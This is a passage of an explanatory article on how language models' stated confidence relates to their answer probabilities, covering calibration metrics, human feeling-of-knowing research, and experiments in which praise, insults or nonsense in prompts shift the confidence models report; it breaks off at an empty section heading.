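# How framing, hints and user pushback change the confidence that language models state

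## What stated confidence is, and two theories of where it comes from

A large language model's stated confidence is the number or phrase it writes when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. Research papers also call this verbalized, verbal or linguistic confidence. Anyone who can see the model's output scores can also measure the probability the model assigned to the answer. Researchers have not settled whether stated confidence depends on that probability or on other things in the conversation. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change the wording around a question and measure which of the two changes.

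Take a multiple-choice question: is the capital of Australia (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne or (D) Perth? Suppose that a model answers B and that, when the user asks how confident it is, it writes "95%". Before it wrote the letter B, the model computed a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol.) Suppose the logits for the four letters were 2, 4, 1 and 0. Exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, and for B this gives

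$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{2}+e^{4}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{65.7} \approx 0.83.$$

That is the answer probability. In this made-up example, the model states 95% but its scores imply 83%. Language models are not built in a way that forces these two numbers to agree. The model produced the text "95" the same way it produced "B", by giving those tokens a high score as a continuation of the conversation so far.

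### Other ways to read confidence from a model

Most answers run to more than one token. Suppose a model gives the capital of Papua New Guinea as "Port Moresby", in three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. Their product is 0.51, but products shrink as answers grow, and a correct ten-word answer would look doubtful merely for being long. Sequence likelihood removes most of this effect by averaging the log-probabilities before exponentiating:

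$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln 0.90+\ln 0.60+\ln 0.95}{3}\right)\approx 0.80.$$

A high value means that the words follow one another smoothly, which is not quite the same as the claim being likely to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word fits well after the ones before it.

P(True) comes closer to measuring whether the model considers an answer true. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token "true". If the model gives 0.88 to "true" and 0.12 to "false", P(True) is 0.88. The researcher asks for a self-assessment, as with stated confidence, but takes the result from the output scores.

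Researchers can also sample. Suppose one of them puts the Australia question to a model ten times as an open question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Seven replies mean Canberra ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra"), two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Semantic entropy is the uncertainty over these meanings. In its simplest form it groups the replies by what they mean and computes the entropy of the group shares,

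$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80,$$

where 0 would mean that all ten replies agreed and 1.10 that they split evenly over three cities. A high value therefore indicates low confidence. Without the grouping, the different wordings of "Canberra" would count as disagreement.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers judge these numbers by comparing them with the share of answers that are right. A model is well calibrated when the two agree, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right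 (75%), and it states 70% on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high the scores are overall. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct answers have scores of 90 and 80 and two wrong ones have 85 and 60, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every correct answer above every wrong one give 1.

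A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Xiong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, which looks excellent. But confidence that never varies cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5 by definition. AUROC is therefore more useful than ECE for judging whether stated confidence reflects something inside the model.

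The type of model tested also matters. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its replies. This later training can change both the model's answer probabilities and how it talks about its certainty, so results from base models may not carry over to chat assistants, or vice versa.

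### What early stated confidence looked like

Xiong and colleagues did much to establish how models state confidence when they haven't been trained specifically to do so. They studied stated confidence because providers of closed commercial models often returned only text, without the probabilities. They asked five models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2) to answer questions from eight datasets and give a confidence with each answer. Most of the stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. People use numbers in much the same way, and Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating the way people express confidence in their training text.

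The stated confidences were poor indicators of whether answers were correct. With the plain prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, mainly because accuracy rose considerably while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. In some settings, agreement among repeated answers was a much better indicator. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, AUROC was 0.55 using a single stated confidence and 0.93 using agreement among five sampled answers. The model's answers evidently contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence left out.

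This finding describes models that are now several generations old, and the clustering doesn't show where the stated number comes from. Models that copy the way people talk would be expected to give round, high numbers, but a model with a good internal signal could also give them if it reported that signal on a coarse and inflated scale.

### People: access to a memory trace, or inference from cues

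Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether people detect their confidence in their own memory or work it out. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) studied people who could not recall an answer but felt sure they knew it. Participants first tried to recall the answer, then judged whether they would recognise it, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the feeling of knowing predicted fairly well which unrecalled answers people would recognise.

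Hart thought the feeling of knowing came from a monitor that detects whether an item is in storage. On this direct-access view, the judgment is based on the memory trace itself. Such a monitor would be useful because it would stop people from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, likens it to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without anyone having to open it.

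But Hart measured the feeling and the memory together without trying to separate them, and a judgment can be accurate without direct access to the memory. Koriat proposed instead that people try to retrieve the answer and judge by how much comes to mind and how easily. They cannot directly check whether the fragments they retrieve are correct, but the method works because an item in memory tends to bring up more correct fragments than wrong ones. The theory also predicts that the judgment should fail when wrong fragments come to mind, because they should raise the feeling of knowing just as correct ones do.

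Koriat tested this on 30 students at the University of Haifa. Each saw a string of four consonants for one second, spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, and then reported as many of the letters as they could remember. They could leave gaps, and they lost all their points for a trial if they reported even one wrong letter. They then rated their chance of picking the string out of eight, on a scale from 0 to 100, and took that test. The mean rating rose with the number of letters reported, from 18 with none to 88 with four. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons and worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials a participant reported all four letters of the previous string, all of them wrong for the current one, and the mean rating was 90.

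Higher ratings still usually went with a greater chance of being right, because 88.8% of all the letters reported were correct. Koriat did not plant the wrong letters, so this evidence is correlational, and some of the combinations rest on very few trials. Still, it is hard to see why wrong letters would raise the ratings if the ratings came from checking how strongly the string was stored.

Other experimenters made a question more familiar without teaching people its answer. Reder had found in 1987 that people can decide whether they probably know an answer considerably faster than they can begin to say it, and that making pairs of words from a question familiar beforehand could produce a false feeling of knowing. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people practice on arithmetic problems and had them decide very quickly whether to retrieve or calculate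 each answer. Some test problems kept the practised numbers but changed the operator, so nobody could have memorised the answer. People were still more likely to choose retrieval when the numbers were familiar. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not just an early stage of retrieving the answer.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, changed recall and the feeling of knowing independently of each other. Their participants learned word pairs, with the first word later serving as the cue for recalling the second, the target. Some participants generated the target and others read it. Generating it improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. Participants had also rated half of the cue words for pleasantness beforehand, which made those words more familiar. This raised the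 feeling of knowing without affecting recall. In a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, priming the target also raised the judgments, and Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth experiment to remedy difficulties in the design.

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) extended the argument to predictions that people make while learning. Students studied 50 word pairs for five seconds each and, after each pair, estimated their chance of recalling the second word from the first. Half of the students then studied the same list again. The second presentation raised recall by 30 percentage points but predictions by only 16. Recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, while predictions were 35 points higher. Koriat argued that if the students had based their predictions on the strength of a memory trace, anything that strengthened the trace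 should have changed recall and predictions similarly. They gave plenty of weight to how easy a pair looked but too little to having studied it twice.

Students who saw the same list twice also became more underconfident, with their predictions falling short of their actual recall by an average of 18 points, up from 5. Yet they got better at distinguishing the pairs they would recall from those they would not. ECE measures the first kind of change and AUROC the second.

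Koriat sorted the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues belong to the item, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues are internal signals, such as how readily the answer comes to mind or how familiar the question feels. A person making an inference from cues can therefore use internal signals without having direct access to the memory itself.

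Cues can also arrive after the answer. In experiments that Wells and Bradfield published in 1998, participants watched an event and then tried to identify the culprit from a line-up that did not contain him, so everyone who picked a face was wrong. The experimenters told some of these witnesses that they had identified the suspect. Those witnesses later remembered being more confident when they chose than those who were not told this, and they also gave more favourable accounts of the conditions in which they had seen the culprit. The feedback came too late to affect how well they had seen him or whom they chose, so it can only have changed how they reconstructed the past.

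*Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, a field study in *Psychological Science*, covers 134 witnesses to real crimes who answered questions at a British identification suite before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler (a person in the line-up whom the police do not suspect). Before they learned this, their answers to several questions reliably distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler. A confidence report can thus be informative when first given, yet a later remark can still change it. This evidence is less clean than the laboratory evidence, because learning that they picked the police's suspect gives witnesses some reason to think they were right.

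### How far the comparison carries over to language models

Under the direct readout hypothesis, a model's stated confidence reports the same internal signal that produced the answer. Under the rival hypothesis, cue-based reconstruction, the model infers its confidence when asked, from features of the question, the answer and the conversation. Many of the manipulations used on people, such as priming the words of a question or telling a witness that they chose correctly, can be adapted to models. A researcher can add irrelevant wording to the prompt, and a user can tell the model that it is wrong. Researchers can also read the model's answer probability directly, whereas Koriat had to infer the strength of a memory from later performance, so they can formally test direct readout in a model.

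However, the comparison is loose in a way that affects almost every experiment of this kind. Schwartz and Metcalfe could make a cue word familiar without improving anyone's memory for the target, but this separation is much harder to achieve with a language model. The model's weights, fixed after training, serve as its long-term memory. Its context (the text of the conversation so far) contains the question and the model's earlier answers, and also serves as its working memory. If a researcher inserts an irrelevant sentence before the answer as a cue for the confidence judgment, the model also uses that sentence to compute the answer, so the answer probability may shift as well. If stated confidence changes with that probability, either hypothesis can explain the result.

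The timing also differs. Most of the human experiments concern answers that a person has failed to recall or will have to recall later, while a model usually rates an answer already in the text. The eyewitness studies are a closer match, but the witness remembers choosing. A model given a question and an answer in a fresh prompt, with a line attributing the answer to it, has only the text to go by.

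Koriat's mnemonic cues also make the two hypotheses harder to distinguish. If ease of retrieval is a legitimate cue for a person, then answer probability, or some internal correlate of it, could be one for a model. A model that infers its confidence might use that signal along with several others, and its stated confidence would then correlate with answer probability under cue-based reconstruction as well as under direct readout. A correlation alone therefore cannot decide between the hypotheses, and testing them requires a manipulation that should change one measure but not the other.

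### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists who study decisions draw a related distinction. In a first-order account, confidence is the strength of the signal that made the decision. For example, when a person judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, the direction favored by the accumulated evidence determines the choice, and how strongly the evidence favors it determines the confidence. In a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision, using information that partly differs from the information that produced the choice. Only a second-order system can commit to an answer and then detect that it is probably wrong, because a pure first-order system has no evidence about the answer beyond the evidence that produced it.

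*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies both accounts to language models. In the first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. In the second-order account, it reflects a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions and had it choose among ten verbal classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model favoured the higher classes but used both ends of the scale. Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71, somewhat better than Xiong and colleagues had found three years earlier with other models and questions.

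Kumaran and colleagues then regressed stated confidence on six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, which together explained about 10% of its variation. Yet the average log-probability alone predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.75. Stated confidence and average log-probability therefore both helped predict whether the answer was right, but had surprisingly little in common. The analysis was linear and covered only one model, and a readout that heavily distorted the signal could also lower the 10% figure. Even so, a simple first-order account has trouble explaining this result.

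This does not favour cue-based reconstruction over cached confidence, the explanation that Kumaran and colleagues themselves prefer. "Second-order" describes what information goes into a confidence judgment, while "reconstruction" adds the claim that the judgment forms after the request. Under cached confidence, the model forms an internal evaluation as it completes the answer and retrieves it later. Such a model would show a gap between stated confidence and answer probability without reconstructing anything when asked.

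## How a dissociation is measured, and how it can mislead

Direct readout makes a prediction that researchers can check without knowing how the readout works. Write $p$ for the probability that a model gives its answer and $c$ for the confidence it states. If $c$ is some fixed function of $p$,

$$c = f(p),$$

then a change of prompt that leaves $p$ where it was must also leave $c$ where it was. The shape of $f$ doesn't matter. The model could inflate every value or round it to the nearest five, and the prediction would still hold.

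Few changes of wording leave $p$ exactly alone, so researchers need a form of the test that lets both numbers move. Given $p$, the presence of the cue should carry no further information about $c$:

$$P(c \mid p, \text{cue}) = P(c \mid p, \text{no cue}).$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Suppose a model states 85% confidence on average for answers to which it gives a probability of about 0.8. An insult in the prompt then lowers the probability of many answers from 0.9 to 0.8. Under direct readout, the stated confidence for those answers can fall, but it should still average 85% for answers that now have a probability of 0.8. If it averages 75%, the insult affected stated confidence in some way that $p$ does not account for. This form of the test also allows for randomness in $c$, as long as the cue doesn't alter it.

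A failed test rules out only a fixed readout of the $p$ that the researcher measured. Suppose the model reports some other internal signal, and $p$ is only a rough measure of that signal. A cue that weakens the signal could then lower $c$ by more than the change in $p$ predicts, even though $c$ is a pure readout of the signal. This is a realistic concern because Kumaran and colleagues could predict little of stated confidence from token probabilities.

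### Comparing each question with itself

Researchers usually ask every question twice, with and without the cue, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. They record the answer, $c$, $p$ and whether the answer is correct. Pairing removes differences in difficulty between questions, which would otherwise obscure the effect of the cue. They can then compare the average change in $c$ with the average change in $p$, compare the correlation between $c$ and $p$ in the two conditions, or regress $c$ on $p$ and the presence of the cue. Direct readout predicts that the cue's coefficient in this regression is zero, if the regression captures the true shape of $f$.

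If a hint changes the model's answer from B to C, the two values of $p$ describe different options and cannot be compared directly. Dropping such questions leaves mainly those on which the model was most confident to begin with. The researcher can instead read the probability of B under both prompts, but then $c$ must also refer to B both times. A challenge such as "Are you sure?" comes after the model has computed the original $p$, so it cannot change that value. A fall in $c$ is then informative only if the researcher reads the probability of the answer again with the challenge in the context.

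### Small changes near certainty

Suppose that an insult lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.97 and $c$ from 0.90 to 0.80. Stated confidence seems to have moved five times as far. Yet the chance of error implied by $p$ has tripled, from 1% to 3%, while the chance implied by $c$ has only doubled. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, reflect this:

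$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}-\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03}\approx 1.12,\qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}-\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 0.81.$$

On this scale, the answer probability moved further than the stated confidence. Both scales are valid. Log-odds are closer to the model's own arithmetic, because with two options they equal the difference between the logits, while raw probabilities are closer to what a user cares about. The finding that probabilities move less than stated confidence is weak if it holds on only one scale.

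The direction in which $p$ and $c$ move is a safer guide than the size of the change. No increasing function can turn a fall in $p$ into a rise in $c$, so opposite movements on the same question count against direct readout on any scale. Opposite movements in averages across questions do not count against it, because a model that follows one fixed rule can produce them. Suppose a model states 60% when $p$ is 0.50, 70% when it is 0.55, and 95% whenever it is 0.90 or more. If a cue lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.90 on one question and raises it from 0.50 to 0.55 on another, average $p$ falls from 0.745 to 0.725 while average $c$ rises from 77.5% to 82.5%.

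The problem of scale is worse in instruction-tuned models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models and found that larger instruction-tuned ones often give their chosen answer a probability near 1. If there are two options and the chosen one's logit is higher by 10, $p$ is 0.99995. A cue that cuts the lead to 7 lowers $p$ to 0.9991, but a table with two decimals would show 1.00 both times. The log-odds change by 3, nearly three times as much as in the example above. A report that $p$ "did not move" therefore means little unless it also gives the logits.

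### A shift in confidence or a loss of tracking

Stated confidence also clusters near the top of its scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. Of 15,000 stated scores, 13,121 were 90 or above. The researchers also let the models bet on their answers, gaining one point if right and losing two if wrong, or pass for no points. Passing makes sense only when confidence is below two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Models may overstate their confidence more in numbers than in words. In uncertain cases, the model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a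 numeric scale.

A model that already states 95% or 100% has little room to respond to praise, so a cue that pushes confidence upward can look harmless merely because of the ceiling. Crowding also affects correlations. Suppose that four questions have the same $p$ in every condition, and that two different cues each raise average stated confidence by 15 points:

| Answer probability | Stated, no cue | Stated, cue A | Stated, cue B |
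|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Average stated | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation with answer probability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Both cues break conditional independence, since $c$ changed and $p$ did not. Under cue A, stated confidence may still depend on $p$ but be higher for the same value of $p$. Under cue B, it has mostly stopped tracking $p$. A study that reports only averages can't distinguish these effects, and one that reports only correlations would miss the effect of cue A.

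A lower correlation can come from the ceiling on stated confidence. If the four stated values start at 80, 90, 95 and 100 and a cue adds ten points to each, capped at 100, they become 90, 100, 100 and 100. The correlation with $p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.77, although the cue only pushed the values upward. Researchers should therefore report the spread of stated confidence and the number of ties alongside any correlation.

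A narrow range does not force a correlation to zero, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify which answer a teenager had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.7 points, but that confidence was reliably higher when the model was wrong.

Calibration error can also fall without the model getting better at telling which answers are wrong. If a model uniformly overstates its confidence by 15 points, any remark that lowers its stated confidence by 15 points will reduce its ECE.

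The way a researcher asks for confidence affects what a model states, even without a cue in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as the bet. Rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats put the answers in the same order. When the formats rank answers so differently, a weak correlation between $c$ and $p$ is unsurprising. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, found more consistent results for GPT-4o mini. On PopQA, one of the datasets that Ghosh and colleagues also used, the model's stated confidence tracked token probability reasonably well and changed little across four paraphrases of the prompt. However, the two studies tested different models, and the paraphrases kept the structure of the response the same, which is an easier test than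 replacing a number with a bet. Either way, a cue experiment needs the same confidence request in both conditions.

### Which probability?

When an answer has several tokens, the researcher has to choose which string to score, how to combine its tokens and what text to put in front of it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much these choices matter. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They used a single prompt to ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

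Kim and Kang then held the guess, the stated probability and the grading fixed. Only the reading of the token probabilities changed. They fed the same guess back to the model after different openings and computed its sequence likelihood each time. Averaged over the 20 settings, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702. The likelihoods compare with it as follows:

| Text before the guess | Mean sequence likelihood | AUROC of likelihood | Stated AUROC minus likelihood AUROC |
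|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| Question alone, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| Original prompt, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 | −0.055 |

A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that the models' stated confidence ranked their answers better than their probabilities did, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite from the same answers and stated numbers. With the bare question, the difference in ECE between the two measures was 0.304 in size, and switching to the original prompt changed it by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the starting difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Under each metric, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches that the confidence intervals supported.

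Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of the likelihood from 0.549 to 0.722. Presumably a bare question leaves open whether the reply will be a full sentence, so a short answer has a low probability for reasons unrelated to its truth. The request for a probability mattered much less. When the reply opened with "Guess:", adding that request left AUROC at 0.76, though it raised the average likelihood from 0.663 to 0.732.

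The choice of which answer to score also had a large effect. Some researchers score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. With the original prompt, this lowered the mean likelihood from 0.732 to 0.273 and moved the ECE difference by 0.224. It also made the likelihood look like a better predictor of correctness, because the reference answer's likelihood averaged 0.460 when the model had answered correctly and 0.105 when it had not. But $p$ and $c$ then describe different answers, so a difference between them is no evidence about readout. Using the first token's probability instead of the whole answer's likelihood had a smaller effect, moving the ECE difference by 0.05 to 0.06. Across the six combinations of opening and token rule, the sign of the comparison varied in 9 settings under ECE and in 17 under AUROC.

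One of Kim and Kang's checks is relevant to cue experiments. They obtained a second answer to each question from the same model, using a prompt that did not ask for confidence. The two answers had almost the same likelihood after the bare question, but in the original prompt, the answer produced with that prompt scored 0.187 higher than the other. This gap would be expected under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so chooses an answer that suits its prompt. If a researcher takes an answer from a plain prompt and scores it again with an insult added, some fall in $p$ is therefore likely just because the prompt has changed from the one that produced the answer. A neutral sentence about as long as the insult gives a fairer baseline than no added sentence.

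The effect of context persisted in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and was about half as large in base models. It was much weaker with lettered options, where the ECE difference moved by 0.057 or less in all of the five models but Qwen3.5-9B, and the measure with the better AUROC never changed. Cue experiments that use multiple-choice questions are therefore more reliable than those that score free text. Kim and Kang did not test cues, so their numbers indicate how far an ordinary change of prompt can move $p$, but not how far an insult or a hint would move it.

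They also found that stated confidence depends on spelling. On TriviaQA, models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of a correct answer than in another accepted form, but only 7 points more than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. The models could be responding to a superficial cue. But the standard form was also much closer to what the models wrote, so confidence based on how likely a model was to write each answer might show the same pattern.

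### Answer probability is not the truth about uncertainty

Kim and Kang's results make it hard to treat $p$ as what the model really believes and $c$ as a distorted report of it. The average likelihood of the same answers was higher than accuracy in all 20 settings when measured in the original prompt, but lower than accuracy in 18 when measured after the bare question. The answers therefore looked overconfident or underconfident depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat answer probability as one signal that researchers can access, not as a standard of correctness. If a cue makes $c$ depart from $p$, stated confidence may have become more accurate.

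Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, concluded that probabilities are a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. They asked four models to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer, and compared these labels with labels based on a cut-off in average log-probability, which they tuned on separate questions. For Llama 2, the cut-off labels matched whether the answer was correct on 72.5% of questions, compared with 45.1% for the model's own labels. However, Llama 2 answered only 29.6% of the questions correctly, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70.4%. Much of the cut-off's advantage came from tuning it for a model that was usually wrong.

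Early studies also measured how closely the two numbers agree when there is no cue. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave six models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They then showed each model its own answer, attributed to "a language model", and asked for one of six labels from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain". For GPT-4, the rank correlation between label and answer probability ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 across datasets. It ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 for an early GPT-3 model and from −0.14 to 0.15 for two small open models. The small models often failed to return a valid label, so their low correlations are hard to interpret.

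Ni and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 between stated confidence and answer probability on individual questions. When they sorted the questions by probability into ten bins and correlated the averages, most values rose to between 0.75 and 0.95, although one was 0.12. Averaging hides disagreement on individual questions, which are what the predictions of readout concern. A two-word scale also limits the correlation. ChatGPT wrote "uncertain" for about 21% of the questions in one dataset, and even if those had been exactly its least probable answers, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.71, compared with the observed 0.22.

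These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and they are limited as baselines. Kumar and colleagues read the probability in a prompt that did not mention confidence, while Ni and colleagues used a prompt that asked for it. Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen such comparisons from twelve studies and found explicit statements of which kind of prompt was used for only eleven of the comparisons. Six of those used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

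### Closed models

Researchers can't run the full test on several closed models because the provider withholds the probabilities or returns them only in some modes. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the setting that requests log-probabilities as "Ignored". On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that none of the company's reasoning models since o1-preview, including GPT-5, had offered them. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from those models with reasoning switched off, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found uneven support among GPT-5.4 models. On Google's forum, *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash returned an error when asked for them, saying they were not supported. These are mostly users' accounts of particular versions,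 and access can change.

Without the answer probability $p$, a researcher can show that a cue changes what a model states but not whether $p$ changed too. Sampling can partly substitute for $p$, since the share of repeated replies that give the same answer estimates that answer's probability. The estimate is imprecise when the probability is close to 1. Ten samples would all agree 90% of the time if the true probability were 0.99 and 74% of the time if it were 0.97, so telling those two values apart takes hundreds of samples per question.

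Turning reasoning off to obtain probabilities means testing the model in a different mode from the one many users rely on. But with reasoning on, once a model has written that the answer must be B, the probability of the token "B" will be close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. The direct tests of conditional independence therefore come mainly from open models, often much smaller than the leading closed ones, answering briefly and without reasoning first.

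## Irrelevant wording: praise, insults, nonsense and example scores

An insult carries no information about the capital of Australia, so under direct readout it should change a model's stated confidence only by changing the probability the model gives its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested insults, praise and nonsense in their comparison of 30 open models. They also measured how closely stated confidence matches answer probability when the prompt contains no such remark.

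### Thirty models without a remark

The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and answered up to 200 questions in each of eight multiple-choice tasks, from judging grammar to general knowledge. In a single reply, a model wrote an option letter and then a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated the answer probability by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the option letters. On individual questions, the correlation between this probability and the confidence score averaged only 0.135 across models, tasks and prompts. A linear relation of that strength accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

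Zhang and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.48, when they averaged answer probability and stated confidence within each combination of model, task and prompt and compared the averages across combinations. Much of this correlation comes from mixing base and instruction-tuned models, because instruction-tuned models tend to have both higher answer probabilities and higher stated confidence. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

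A high correlation between stated confidence and answer probability on individual questions isn't always a good sign. In one task, Ruin Names, models pick the option that is a humorous edit of a name, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. Models did rather badly on it, yet their stated confidence followed answer probability more closely than on most tasks. The researchers suspect that confidence on this task reflects how familiar the spelling looks. If so, a superficial feature of the options could affect both measures, and they would correlate whether or not the model derives one from the other.

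For free-text answers, the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversing its sign so that higher values mean more confidence. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The researchers averaged stated confidence over five sampled replies here, which removes some noise, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.135. They still suggest that the weak agreement on multiple-choice tasks is not a fixed property of the models.

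### What the remarks did

For the cue experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote three critical remarks, three approving ones and three irrelevant ones, and placed one before the task. One critical remark began "You don't know anything about logic, reasoning, math or grammar". An approving one was "Your last answer was perfect", although the model had not yet answered anything, so this manipulation differs from challenging an answer the model has given. One irrelevant remark was "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy".

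The experiment used all eight multiple-choice tasks but only three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Judging by their names, these are base models. The researchers also tried an instruction to make sure that the stated confidence "reflects the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits". (Softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities.) The averages over models and tasks were as follows:

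| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to report softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense each raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with answer probability. All six changes were significant at the 5% level, but only three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight tests in the comparison (p < 0.00625): the higher confidence after praise, and the lower correlations after criticism and after nonsense.

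The shifts in average confidence are small, and even praise added less than 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. But the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability fell by about half after praise and by almost as much after criticism. Both can easily happen when most scores are already high. Suppose a model states 9 for 90 answers with a probability of 0.9, and 3 for ten answers with a probability of 0.5. Its average is 8.4 and the correlation is 1. If a remark raises six of the ten low scores to 9, the average goes up by only 0.36, but the correlation drops to 0.61. In such a distribution, the few low scores carry most of the information about answer probability, but raising them hardly changes the average.

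Criticism raised confidence, which is surprising because models that took the remarks at face value should have become more confident after praise and less confident after criticism. Nonsense is the more useful baseline because it adds text without adding an opinion. Compared with nonsense, average confidence was 0.04 lower after criticism and 0.15 higher after praise, but the published comparison does not test either difference. Nonsense alone produced about two thirds to three quarters of the fall in correlation that criticism and praise did. Most of the effect may therefore come from putting any unexpected sentence before the task.

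Praise is arguably relevant. One of the approving remarks told the model that it was very reliable at the task, and a person who believed that would have some reason to be more confident. A rise in confidence after praise is therefore weaker evidence of irrational influence than a rise after the sentence about the toaster.

### What the experiment leaves open

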